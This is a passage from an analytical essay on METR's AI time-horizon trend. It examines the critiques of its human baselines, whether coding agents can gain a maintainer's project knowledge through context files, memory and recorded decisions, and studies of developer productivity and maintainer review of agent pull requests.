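Witkin also objects to paying baseliners by the hour, since people who take longer earn more. METR paid $50–100 an hour plus two bonuses, both based on the average time baseliners spent on the task. The bonus for success was that average multiplied by half the hourly rate. The bonus for speed was the average multiplied by the full hourly rate, and only the fastest person received it. Witkin argues that an average baseliner was too unlikely to win the speed bonus for it to outweigh the hourly wage.

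How much this matters depends on whether the baseliners had other tasks waiting. Someone who can start another task immediately earns the hourly wage at any pace and collects more success bonuses by finishing sooner, but someone who has run out of tasks earns more by going slowly. HCAST's 140 baseliners made 563 attempts, about four each, so some of them may well have run out. Kwa and colleagues worried instead that the scheme rewarded people for quitting early, but nobody has measured either effect.

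Witkin's third point about the baselines is that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times, because the ratings are kept fixed when the intervals are calculated. Witkin expects the missing uncertainty to be enormous, since each task has about three successful baselines. ErnestScribbler has since estimated that including it widens the intervals for horizons by only 14%. Random errors on individual tasks mostly cancel across a suite of this size, but an error shared by all the baseliners does not.

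Part of Witkin's case is that models may have seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training, which would raise their horizons. He matched 35 of the HCAST task families that METR used to descriptions in the original HCAST paper. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. METR's March note tested a version of this concern by dropping the 34 of 228 tasks whose statements and solutions were both public. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5–10%. The horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7.2, mostly because it did very well on the public RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. METR thinks the drop probably reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate for a very capable model.

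### Could the gap change the trend?

Kwa and colleagues wrote that even if their absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still predict that within a decade agents will complete much of the software work that takes people days or weeks. An error that large would shift the predicted dates by 3.3 doublings, which is less than two years on their original trend. The January note also treats the long-run doubling time, and the date at which it implies month-long horizons, as the results that mattered most.

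Witkin responds that the errors vary with task length. He thinks very short tasks take everyone about the same time, while long tasks might take much less time if people with the right expertise did them. In the formula above, d would then be greater than 1, and the true doubling time would be longer than METR's. For example, if an expert takes one minute on a task rated at one minute but only one hour on a task rated at eight hours, d is about 1.5, and a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 5.4 months.

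In the available timings, on both METR's own issues and SWE-bench Verified, outsiders lost proportionally more time on the short tasks. This makes d less than 1, so progress is faster when measured in insiders' time. The timings are few, and neither set of tasks is part of METR's suite. But Witkin offers no timings showing that outsiders lose proportionally more on long tasks, so his conclusion that the true doubling time is longer is a guess.

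METR gives a different reply in its January note: the suite's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so an error that grows or shrinks with task length has little effect on the doubling time. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the shortest ratings were right and the longest were five times too long, with the error growing steadily in between, the true range would be 11 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 20% longer than METR's estimate. If the shortest ratings were five times too long and the longest were right, it would be about 15% shorter.

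This reply works less well for the recent trend, which covers a much smaller range of only 6.5 doublings, from GPT-4's 3.6 minutes to Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours. The same fivefold error spread over that range would change a doubling time of 131 days to about 200 or about 96 days, depending on the error's direction. That is a bigger change than METR got by revising a third of its suite. SWE-bench Verified is an extreme case, because its slowdown falls from 8.4 to 1.1 over fewer than five doublings.

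Readers who defended the graph also cited METR's follow-up work, which found similar exponential trends in other fields. In a discussion on Transformer's site, Witkin replied that many of those benchmarks have the same faults as METR's. For many of them, annotators had guessed how long a task would take instead of timing anyone. This is a reasonable objection to counting the other benchmarks as independent evidence. Guessed times can change a trend considerably, as SWE-bench Verified shows, although there they made progress look faster.

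Estimated human times matter most for the newest models. Faisal reports that the human times in METR's November suite are mostly estimates, and the tasks are much longer than before. What a work-week horizon means therefore depends on whom the estimators had in mind. If they imagined a newcomer, an insider might do the same work in half a week to nearly a full week, under the two better-fitting assumptions in the table. If they imagined someone who already knew the code, as the SWE-bench annotators did, the horizon is already in insiders' time and needs no correction.

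Mixing the two kinds of rating in one suite would distort the trend. A 40-hour week is about 3.5 doublings from GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes. If the long tasks were rated at twice the time a contractor would need, the true number of doublings would be 2.5, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would truly be 5 months. If they were rated at half the time a contractor would need, because the estimators imagined an insider, the true doubling time would be 2.8 months.

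The November update also includes work with no time rating. In one task, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the results. None of the designs was good enough for METR to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", and a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. A METR researcher would start the task knowing which evaluations METR already has and what it needs next, but the models had to find this out, as a contractor would.

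## Can an AI agent acquire what a maintainer knows?

The conversions in the previous section assume that an agent and a contractor find a job about equally hard because both are new to the code, but the two have different things to learn. The contractor on METR's Issue 1 had to find out what DVC was, and baseliners had to remind themselves of things like commands. A current model has little need to do either. On tasks that agents complete, METR finds that they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they look up fewer things and often write the code in one go.

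An agent lacks knowledge specific to one project, such as why the team dropped an earlier design, which of two similar functions it now prefers and what it wants finished this month. Old issues and the notes attached to past changes contain some of this, but the rest exists only in people's heads. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software engineering agents, describes one who has to ask developers why they wrote code a certain way and who points out that the model cannot ask. Some teams set up their agents to pause when such knowledge is missing, so that a developer can find the person who has it and write it down. An agent can therefore learn only what someone has recorded and given it access to, and it may still use that knowledge badly.

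### The context overhang

Albanie thinks that access is the main obstacle. In his comment on METR's paper, he rounds the gap between contractors and maintainers to a factor of ten and attributes most of it to onboarding. He notes that a model reads far faster than a person, but that agents receive very little of what an employee sees while settling into a project. METR's scaffolds gave them no developer chat threads, plans, emails or conversation transcripts, and no terminal histories from earlier work on the same server. He calls this a "context overhang", meaning useful information that exists but that nobody yet puts into the model's input.

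He says the overhang exists because people keep this material in forms meant for other people, and because giving it to a model creates security problems. He guesses that companies will solve both problems, because the material is valuable. Agents should then get most of the benefit that employees get from onboarding, and possibly more, since no employee knows 1,000 issues, 10,000 emails and 100,000 chat threads intimately. Once agents have the most useful sources, each further one should add less.

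Albanie argued that many long and valuable jobs need a lot of context, so a representative task suite has to include more of this work as its tasks get longer. METR's trend comes from self-contained tasks, on which onboarding helps little, so it leaves out the gain agents would get from onboarding. Albanie therefore predicted that the 50% time horizon would soon rise well above METR's trend, sharply at first and then smoothly.

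How sharply the horizon would rise depends on whom METR times. Issue 8 took a maintainer 20 minutes, and a contractor worked on it for 113. Suppose a maintainer's knowledge would make this issue as easy for an agent as a self-contained 20-minute task. The agent's horizon would jump if METR rated the issue at the contractor's 113 minutes, because the agent would get credit for a task more than five times as long, but not if METR rated it at the maintainer's 20. Baseliners usually get the same resources as the agents, so the contractor would get the chat threads too, but would need time to read them. Part of the predicted rise would come from comparing an agent that has had its onboarding with a person who hasn't.

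The line "Resolved to YES, in light of METR's o3 evals" appears below the comment. It doesn't say which question was resolved, but it may refer to a market on the next doubling time that Albanie had opened on Manifold, a site where people bet on predictions. Either way, the evidence is o3's horizon of 110 minutes, about twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released less than two months earlier. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lies above the long-run trend (p = 0.006).

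The horizon did rise faster than the trend, but this doesn't test the explanation, because METR measured o3 on a suite of self-contained tasks, which have no project history or chat threads to supply. Horizons then rose about sixfold more, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, on a larger suite of the same kind, so something other than onboarding must have caused most of that rise. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and links this growth to spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

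A direct test would give an agent the same tasks with and without insiders' knowledge. Researchers have since run several experiments of this kind.

### Instruction files

The easiest way to introduce an agent to a codebase is a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's scaffold loads at the start of every session. It usually contains an overview of the repository, the commands for building and testing, and the project's conventions. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have one.

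AGENTS.md files can make agents faster. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that with the file, the average run took 130 seconds instead of 163, and the model wrote about 20% less text. These figures don't measure whether the agent's work was correct.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how many tasks four agents completed with and without a file of instructions for agents, such as AGENTS.md. They used 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python repositories whose developers had written such a file, and 300 from SWE-bench's popular repositories, which had none. The agents attempted every task without a file and with a model-generated one, and also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own file.

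Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the SWE-bench tasks and 2 points on the others, and raised the cost of running the agents by 20% and 23% respectively. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points and the cost by up to 19%. Chance could easily explain any of these changes in success rate (p = 0.21 for the developers' files).

The agents did follow the instructions. They used a repository's own tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them, and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the code didn't help them reach the relevant files in fewer steps, which makes sense if agents can search a repository quickly anyway. A good overview might still save a human newcomer an hour.

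The design also limited how much the files could help. Many of the original issues were too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each one as a detailed specification. A one-sentence request like METR's Issue 8 would have become a page of exact requirements, including much of what a maintainer knows and a contractor doesn't. Automatic tests then checked whether the code worked, but revealed little about whether it followed the project's conventions.

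In a smaller experiment on why agents fail, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on up to 17 tasks from three Python repositories, for a total of 288 runs. The agents worked with no context file, with the full file in every prompt, or with topic pages to consult when needed. Claude Code passed 53%, 56% and 56% of its runs, respectively, and Codex passed 59%, 57% and 53%. With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point improvement, so it can rule out a very large effect but not a smaller, useful one.

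Khatri then read the near misses, where the agent's code failed only a few tests. One task needed code that renews a login token before it expires, but the agent wrote code that retries after a failure. Another needed a subtle optimisation, and the agent built almost all of it but left a bug. A general guide to the repository would not have contained any of the missing pieces.

In one of the repositories, opshin, the file did contain a time-saving warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per run. That fell to 2.4 times with the warning in every prompt and 1.7 times with the topic pages, and runs were about 24% shorter in both cases. A maintainer would know how long the suite takes, while a newcomer would have to run it to find out. However, the result comes from five tasks, and Codex showed no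 such gain.

### Memory of earlier work

A maintainer learns mostly by fixing things, and an instruction file contains little of that experience. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *MemDev-Bench* to test whether agents can learn the same way. For each of its 555 tasks, drawn from 22 public repositories, they turned earlier pull requests in the same repository into tasks that an agent could attempt. Engineers checked how much each earlier task would help with the later one and removed any that gave away its solution.

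The experiments used the 344 tasks that came from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through the earlier tasks in order and then attempted the target task. The agent received either notes that a memory system had condensed from its earlier work or the full record of that work. The results below are for histories that mixed related and unrelated tasks, as a real project's history does.

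| What the agent had | Hard tasks solved | Easy tasks solved | Steps per hard task | Steps per easy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 35.3% | 94.0% | 185 | 131 |
| Notes from a memory system (average of five systems) | 38.8% | 93.5% | about 180 | 129 |
| Full records of earlier tasks | 37.3% | 92.7% | 115 | 83 |

The 133 hard tasks are the ones the agent failed in at least two of three trial runs without memory. The 50 easy tasks are a sample of the other 211.

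Across the systems and histories, notes turned about 10–13% of attempts at hard tasks from failure into success and 5–10% from success into failure. Chen and colleagues examined 115 failures in which the notes had visibly misled the agent, and found that agents tended to adopt an old solution without checking whether it suited the new task. The most common mistake was applying a past fix to the wrong component. A maintainer can make the same mistake, but she also knows what has changed since the earlier fix.

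These gains are far smaller than a factor of ten. Weighting the hard and easy groups by their sizes (133 and 211) gives a success rate of about 71% without memory, 72% with notes from a mixed history, and 74% with notes from a history of only related tasks. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, memory therefore lengthens the horizon by 5–12%, which is one to three weeks of progress at the current doubling time of 3.6 months. A tenfold gain would be a year of progress. This conversion is rough because it treats all the tasks as equally long.

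Full records saved much more effort. Across all runs, the agent took about a third fewer steps with them than with no history, mostly because it searched and read less and edited in fewer steps. If steps stand in for time, the agent took about 1.5 times as long without a history. Baseliners on the short SWE-bench issues took 8.4 times as long as the estimated time for an engineer who knew the code a little. By this crude comparison, not knowing the code slows an agent much less than it slows a person.

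The comparison probably understates what the agent has to learn. The agent had at most a few dozen records, far less than a maintainer's years of experience. DeepSeek's model may have seen these popular repositories in training, in which case the agent without a history wasn't a complete outsider. The records also made the input several times longer, which offsets some of the saving.

Unlike a contractor, who can spend much of the morning finding the right file, the agent also seldom had trouble with this step. On 68 tasks that it always failed without memory, it already edited 74% of the files that the real fix changed, and memory rarely raised that share. Memory helped a little with choosing the right lines, from 18% to at most 23%.

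Other groups build the memory from the repository's history, which avoids replaying old tasks. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) stores past changes with their messages and linked issues so that an agent can search for similar problems. It also adds summaries of what the most frequently changed parts of the code do. In *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (2026), a model summarises each new change, the system retrieves the relevant summaries while the agent works, and a person reviews each solution before it enters the repository.

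Experiments with such histories must avoid giving away the answer. With web access, Chen and colleagues' agent solved 93% of the tasks without any memory, often by finding the original fix online. Blocking search engines and code-hosting sites cut that to 73%. An agent fixing a new bug at a company has no published fix to find, so only the gains that remain after such blocking would carry over to that work.

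*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a paired test of a small coding agent built on a Gemma 4 model. Reminding the agent of its last finding made no measurable difference.

### Decisions that the code doesn't show

All of these experiments on task success scored the code by running tests, so they mostly missed conventions and priorities, the part of a maintainer's knowledge that an agent is least able to work out alone. Dillon and Varanasi (2026) measured that part directly in *Context-Augmented Code Generation*. They built a small web application and invented 15 team decisions about it. One decision required any function that exports data to keep an audit log, to satisfy a security standard. The code included the function that writes the log, but nothing in the code showed that exports had to use it.

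Claude Code then did eight tasks, each involving two or three of the decisions. It earned 46% of the points for following them when it had only the code, and 95% when it also had a system that retrieved the recorded decisions. A reviewer who didn't know which version was which would have accepted two of the eight code-only pull requests without rework, and all eight of the others.

The authors work for Brief, which makes the retrieval system, and the comparison favours their product in several ways. They chose tasks that an agent would naturally get wrong without the decisions, and had entered those decisions into the system beforehand. The agent using their system also wrote a specification before coding, could consult the system midway, and had 30 minutes instead of 5. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 49-point gain came from the information itself.

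Still, it is the best evidence for Albanie's view, because the agent that wasn't given the decisions had no way to learn the two that left no trace in the code, and it failed both. It also broke three of the eight visible decisions at least once, although the abstract reports that it followed all of them. In one task it found existing code for splitting long lists into pages, concluded that the job was already done, and wrote nothing. An agent can behave like an outsider even when the answer is in the files, as the runs on METR's Issue 11 also suggested.

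Some companies are now using the overhang. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a system in use at the software company SAP. It collects lessons from coding work with the contributor's approval, turns them into questions and answers, screens them for obvious security and privacy risks, and retrieves them for later agents. The system addresses both obstacles that Albanie named. SAP is still evaluating whether it improves the agents' work.

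### Private and very large codebases

Most of the repositories in these experiments are public, so a model may have read their code and discussions in training. In a company's private repository the agent is a more genuine outsider. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains how to measure the difference. Researchers build a second set of tasks that nobody has published, match it to the public set in difficulty, and run the same model on both:

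inflation gap = score on public tasks − score on matched private tasks

The gap combines the effects of familiarity with the repositories, exposure to the solutions and any tuning to the public benchmark. According to the same work, researchers have measured such gaps in question answering and school arithmetic, but those results don't show that a comparable gap exists for coding in whole repositories. So there is no good estimate of how much worse an agent does on a private project than on a well-known one.

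Private code can also be much larger. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) draws 800 code-review tasks from two company repositories with more than 100,000 source files on average, compared with about 3,000 in the open-source projects it uses. If a file has 200 lines and a line takes ten tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), 100,000 files come to 200 million tokens. A model with room for a million tokens could hold half a percent of that at once. Even a model that reads fast needs to know where to look, and a maintainer's memory should be most valuable for that.

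Evidence that agents get lost more easily than people in large repositories is weak so far. Reviewers of a pull request sometimes point to code outside the change, such as an existing function the author should have used. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that such comments become more common as repositories grow, for people's pull requests as well as agents'. The rise was steeper for agents by a factor of 1.15 in one comparison (interval 1.04 to 1.27) and 1.06 in another (0.92 to 1.22), which the study classifies as negligible. But more than half of the comments in the agent group were on pull requests that a developer opened under their own account, and that developer may have supplied what the agent missed.

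Agents fare better in some repositories than in others. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that differences between repositories account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests take to resolve. In the same set of repositories, the between-repository variance was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's (interval 1.41 to 2.18). Differences in written guidance could cause this, as could differences in how willing maintainers are to review an agent's work.

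### Why one month?

Kwa and colleagues treat a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, as a milestone for two reasons. First, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2023 that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people at month-long tasks would be better than people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Second, new hires begin to be useful after about a month, so an agent with that horizon might be able to acquire context as they do, then do high-context tasks and not just self-contained ones.

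METR counts a job as one long task only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. Its example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that completes a month of such work must have built up an understanding of the system, which is a large part of what a new hire does.

But a new hire also learns from colleagues, and METR's self-contained tasks don't include any. A one-month horizon on such tasks would show that an agent can learn from files and its own experiments, but not that it can notice when a convention is undocumented or find out whom to ask about it.

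The milestone also uses a 50% success rate. With a slope of 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of one month has an 80% horizon of about 42 hours. If onboarding takes a month's work, the agent would fail half the time. An employer would not consider a hire with that failure rate successful, although restarting an agent is cheaper than replacing an employee.

An agent may not need a one-month horizon either, because the horizon measures how long a task takes people, and an agent may need far less time. If a team has written down its decisions, an agent can load them in seconds at the start of a two-hour task, as in Dillon and Varanasi's experiment. But maintainers also learn by being there when things happen, such as the next bug or a change in the company's plans, and an agent can't speed that up.

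An employee also keeps what they learn. The contractors' times suggest that getting started in METR's repository takes 80 extra minutes, which is four minutes per issue when spread over 20 issues. An agent that starts every task from scratch, as Chen and colleagues say existing agents typically do, has to learn the repository 20 times. Even an agent with a one-month horizon could spend that month learning a codebase and then begin the next job as a newcomer. To become anything like a maintainer, it would also need a memory that it can trust and correct. In the experiments above, the memory systems made agents fail more than half as many hard tasks as they helped them solve.

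## What do measurements inside working projects show?

The experiments in the previous section gave agents prepared tasks and mostly used tests to score the results. In a working project, someone who knows the code chooses the task, does some of the work and judges the rest. METR has timed such people with and without AI tools, compared reviewers' judgements of agents' pull requests with test results, and spent eleven weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. These studies show how much AI helps people who already have the context and what insiders find wrong with agents' work, but none of them timed an outsider and a maintainer on the same issue.

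### Maintainers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR with 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their repository for five years and made 1,500 commits (recorded changes) to it. The average repository was ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

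The developers listed real issues they wanted to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they didn't have to use it. Without it, they could still use a search engine. They reported their own working times, including time spent on reviewers' requests.

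The developers completed 246 issues averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The issues with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The slowdown that Becker and colleagues report is the effect of changing maintainers' tools. It doesn't measure how much longer outsiders take than maintainers, because everyone in the trial was a maintainer.

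The trial also has data on familiarity for about half of the issues. Before the coin flip, developers rated their experience with that type of task from 1 (never done it before) to 5 (expert). AI slowed them down more on issues they rated 4 or 5 than on the others, and more on issues they could do from memory than on issues where they had to look things up. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence and warn that the trial is too small for firm conclusions about subsets.

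The pattern makes sense if AI mainly saves people the time they would spend finding things out. One developer who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone records a change) estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another saw "no way agent mode can do better than me" on the specialised code that he alone maintains.

However, the ratings measure experience with a type of task, not with a codebase. All 16 developers knew their repositories well, including the one who had never used Git hooks, so the trial can't show how much AI would help someone who knows Git hooks but has never seen the repository.

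One developer commented that the AI behaved like a new contributor and picked the wrong places to edit. Another said they knew a certain line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, but found this very hard to convey to the model.

Becker and colleagues list missing knowledge of this kind as one of five likely causes of the slowdown. The others are the developers' own familiarity with the code, their excessive optimism about AI, the size and complexity of the repositories, and unreliable AI output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed issues reviewing and cleaning up AI output. The trial can't separate these causes, because a large, old project has more for a maintainer to know and more for a model to get wrong.

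The 19% figure applies to tools from early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour, while the best models now have a horizon of about a work week. Becker and colleagues also thought that AI might already speed people up a lot in small new projects or unfamiliar code. If so, AI helps contractors more than maintainers, and repeating METR's four comparisons with AI allowed would show a smaller gap between the two groups.

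### Why METR distrusts its newer data

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with better tools. The 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. In February, METR (2026) reported that the results did not reliably measure how much AI now helps.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
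| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR writes the later results as speedups of "-18%" and "-4%", which are easy to misread because the minus sign means that tasks took less time. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the estimate for the original developers stayed essentially unchanged, but that estimate changed from a time loss to a time saving.

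METR's main worry is that developers avoided the trial, or parts of it, because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The second trial also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably made people more selective. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard for them to say how long each task took.

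Most of these problems hide the cases in which AI helps most. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI speeds up developers more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but it considers its data very weak evidence for how much more.

A reanalysis of the same data supports this reasoning. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have some ability to predict where AI helps, so a trial that loses the tasks where they expect AI to help most will underestimate the average speedup. The largest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%, though the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be partly luck.

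The second trial does not support the idea that familiarity makes AI less useful. If that were true, the new developers should have gained more than the returning developers, because they came from a wider range of projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. They gained less, but the intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference, and so could differences in which tasks each group held back.

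Surveys avoid these selection problems but rely on people's judgement of their own speed, which was badly wrong in the original trial. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents estimated that they had produced 1.3 times as much value with AI in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring experienced maintainers who were slower with AI but believed they were faster. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the survey figures are probably too high.

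METR has since piloted a study design in which everyone does the same task and nobody has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. But participants who share a task won't all have maintained its code for years, so unless METR recruits several maintainers of one repository, this design will measure how much AI helps outsiders.

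### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainer

The trial also produced a set of issues with a record of how long a maintainer took on each. For its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR used 18 of them, which had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, 1.3 hours on average. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a library with eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a testing tool with 100,000. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue. METR scored the results automatically, with the tests maintainers had written for their own solutions, and holistically, by judging whether a project could merge the pull request as it stood.

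The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand, and none was ready to merge.

| Problem | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below project standards | 89% | 75% |
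| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only the problems in the top row are ordinary bugs. The others mostly concern what the project expects of a contribution, and they were about as common whether or not the code worked. All 15 pull requests had at least three of the five problems.

Meeting these expectations takes project knowledge that an outsider can look up. METR checked the issues and concluded that none required private information, because both projects are well documented and discuss their work in public. The agent was therefore missing less information than the contractors were on METR's internal issues. METR suspects that project-specific prompts might close part of the gap.

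In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji in half. The maintainer's version calls a separate function to count the characters and assumes its inputs are valid. The agent wrote its own helper to find the characters and added checks for three kinds of invalid input. Tests that compare outputs for valid inputs wouldn't detect either difference, but a reviewer who knows how the library's code is organized would probably notice both.

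METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the agent's pull requests ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. These are METR's rough guesses, not the maintainers'. If they are right, starting from an agent's draft would save nearly half of the 78 minutes a maintainer needs. The maintainers in the trial had similar models and saved no time, so either the estimates are too low or explaining the job, waiting and checking took more time than the draft saved.

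### Maintainers as judges

METR's reviewers in that study were not maintainers, and 18 issues is a small sample. In the larger study from March 2026, four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by agents. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The pull requests came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

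The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each pull request. METR also gave them 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, although on average they rated them 90% of the way to being acceptable. So even among insiders, whether a nearly acceptable pull request is accepted depends partly on who reviews it.

Averaged over the five models, agents passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, but maintainers would have merged a solution to only about 21%. Maintainers accepted a little over a third of the agents' test-passing pull requests, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR divides the merge rates by 68% to allow for the reviewers' strictness. After this adjustment, the agents' merge rate is 24 percentage points below their test pass rate (standard error 2.7). METR's summary that maintainers would reject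 roughly half of the agents' test-passing work is based on the adjusted rates.

The fitted curve from the first section gives a rough idea of how much this shortens a time horizon. The adjustment lowers the models' success rate from 56% to 32%. When issue length is measured in contractors' time, with a slope of 1, that drop is equivalent to a horizon 2.7 times shorter. With the SWE-bench annotators' estimates instead, the curve is flatter, and the horizon is 6 times shorter if d is 0.56 and 12 times shorter if d is 0.4, the two values worked out earlier.

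This reduction comes from a stricter definition of success, not from familiarity. Contractors would sometimes fail the stricter standard too. Only two of the four contractors on METR's internal issues earned full marks from the maintainers. A fair horizon under that standard would need human times from people whose work had passed the same review. Those times would be longer because they would include documentation and corrections, so they would cancel part of the reduction.

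The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the pull request doesn't solve the problem or has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** it solves the issue but damages something else in the repository.
- **Code quality:** it is too long, poorly written or doesn't follow the project's standards.

Project knowledge matters most for the last two categories. A maintainer knows which other code depends on a function and which style the project prefers. But these categories give only an upper limit on the failures that project knowledge would have prevented, because even someone who knows the project can write verbose code. Many of the rejections were for faulty core functionality, as The Decoder emphasised. These faults are mostly ordinary bugs that the tests missed, although some may come from misunderstanding what the issue asked for.

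The reasons solutions failed changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more broken functionality among its passing solutions. With Claude 4 Opus, many issues moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. This looks more like a problem that training gradually reduces than a fixed barrier for outsiders. METR also found that the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the difference is barely distinguishable from noise when counting only models that led the field at release.

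Several features of the design favour the agents. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed tests, and they ignored missing tests in the pull requests. The changes were also small, averaging 17 lines in the human versions, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning the benchmark because of growing contamination.

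Other features put the agents at a disadvantage. Each had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after review. OpenAI also notes that open-source issues were often only one part of a long exchange between maintainers and contributors, so the description, the merged code and the tests don't always match. An agent given only the issue doesn't see the rest of that exchange. METR claims only that test scores alone overstate how useful agents are, not that agents are incapable of satisfying maintainers.

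For each real issue, METR also asked the maintainers to estimate how long they would take to write the fix from scratch. If METR timed contractors on even 20 of the same issues, it would have five times as many comparisons as it has now, although the maintainers' times would be estimated rather than measured.

Reviewing takes insiders' time even when an agent's work is good. *Vibe Coding* reports data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. In these data, individuals kept their gains from AI up to May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. If the reviewers are mostly the people who know the code best, AI shifts work to them from the people who write the code.

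### AI acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff are insiders who use some of the most capable agents on their own company's code, so the company is a good place to study AI's effect on high-context work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look any outside group has published. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

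METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

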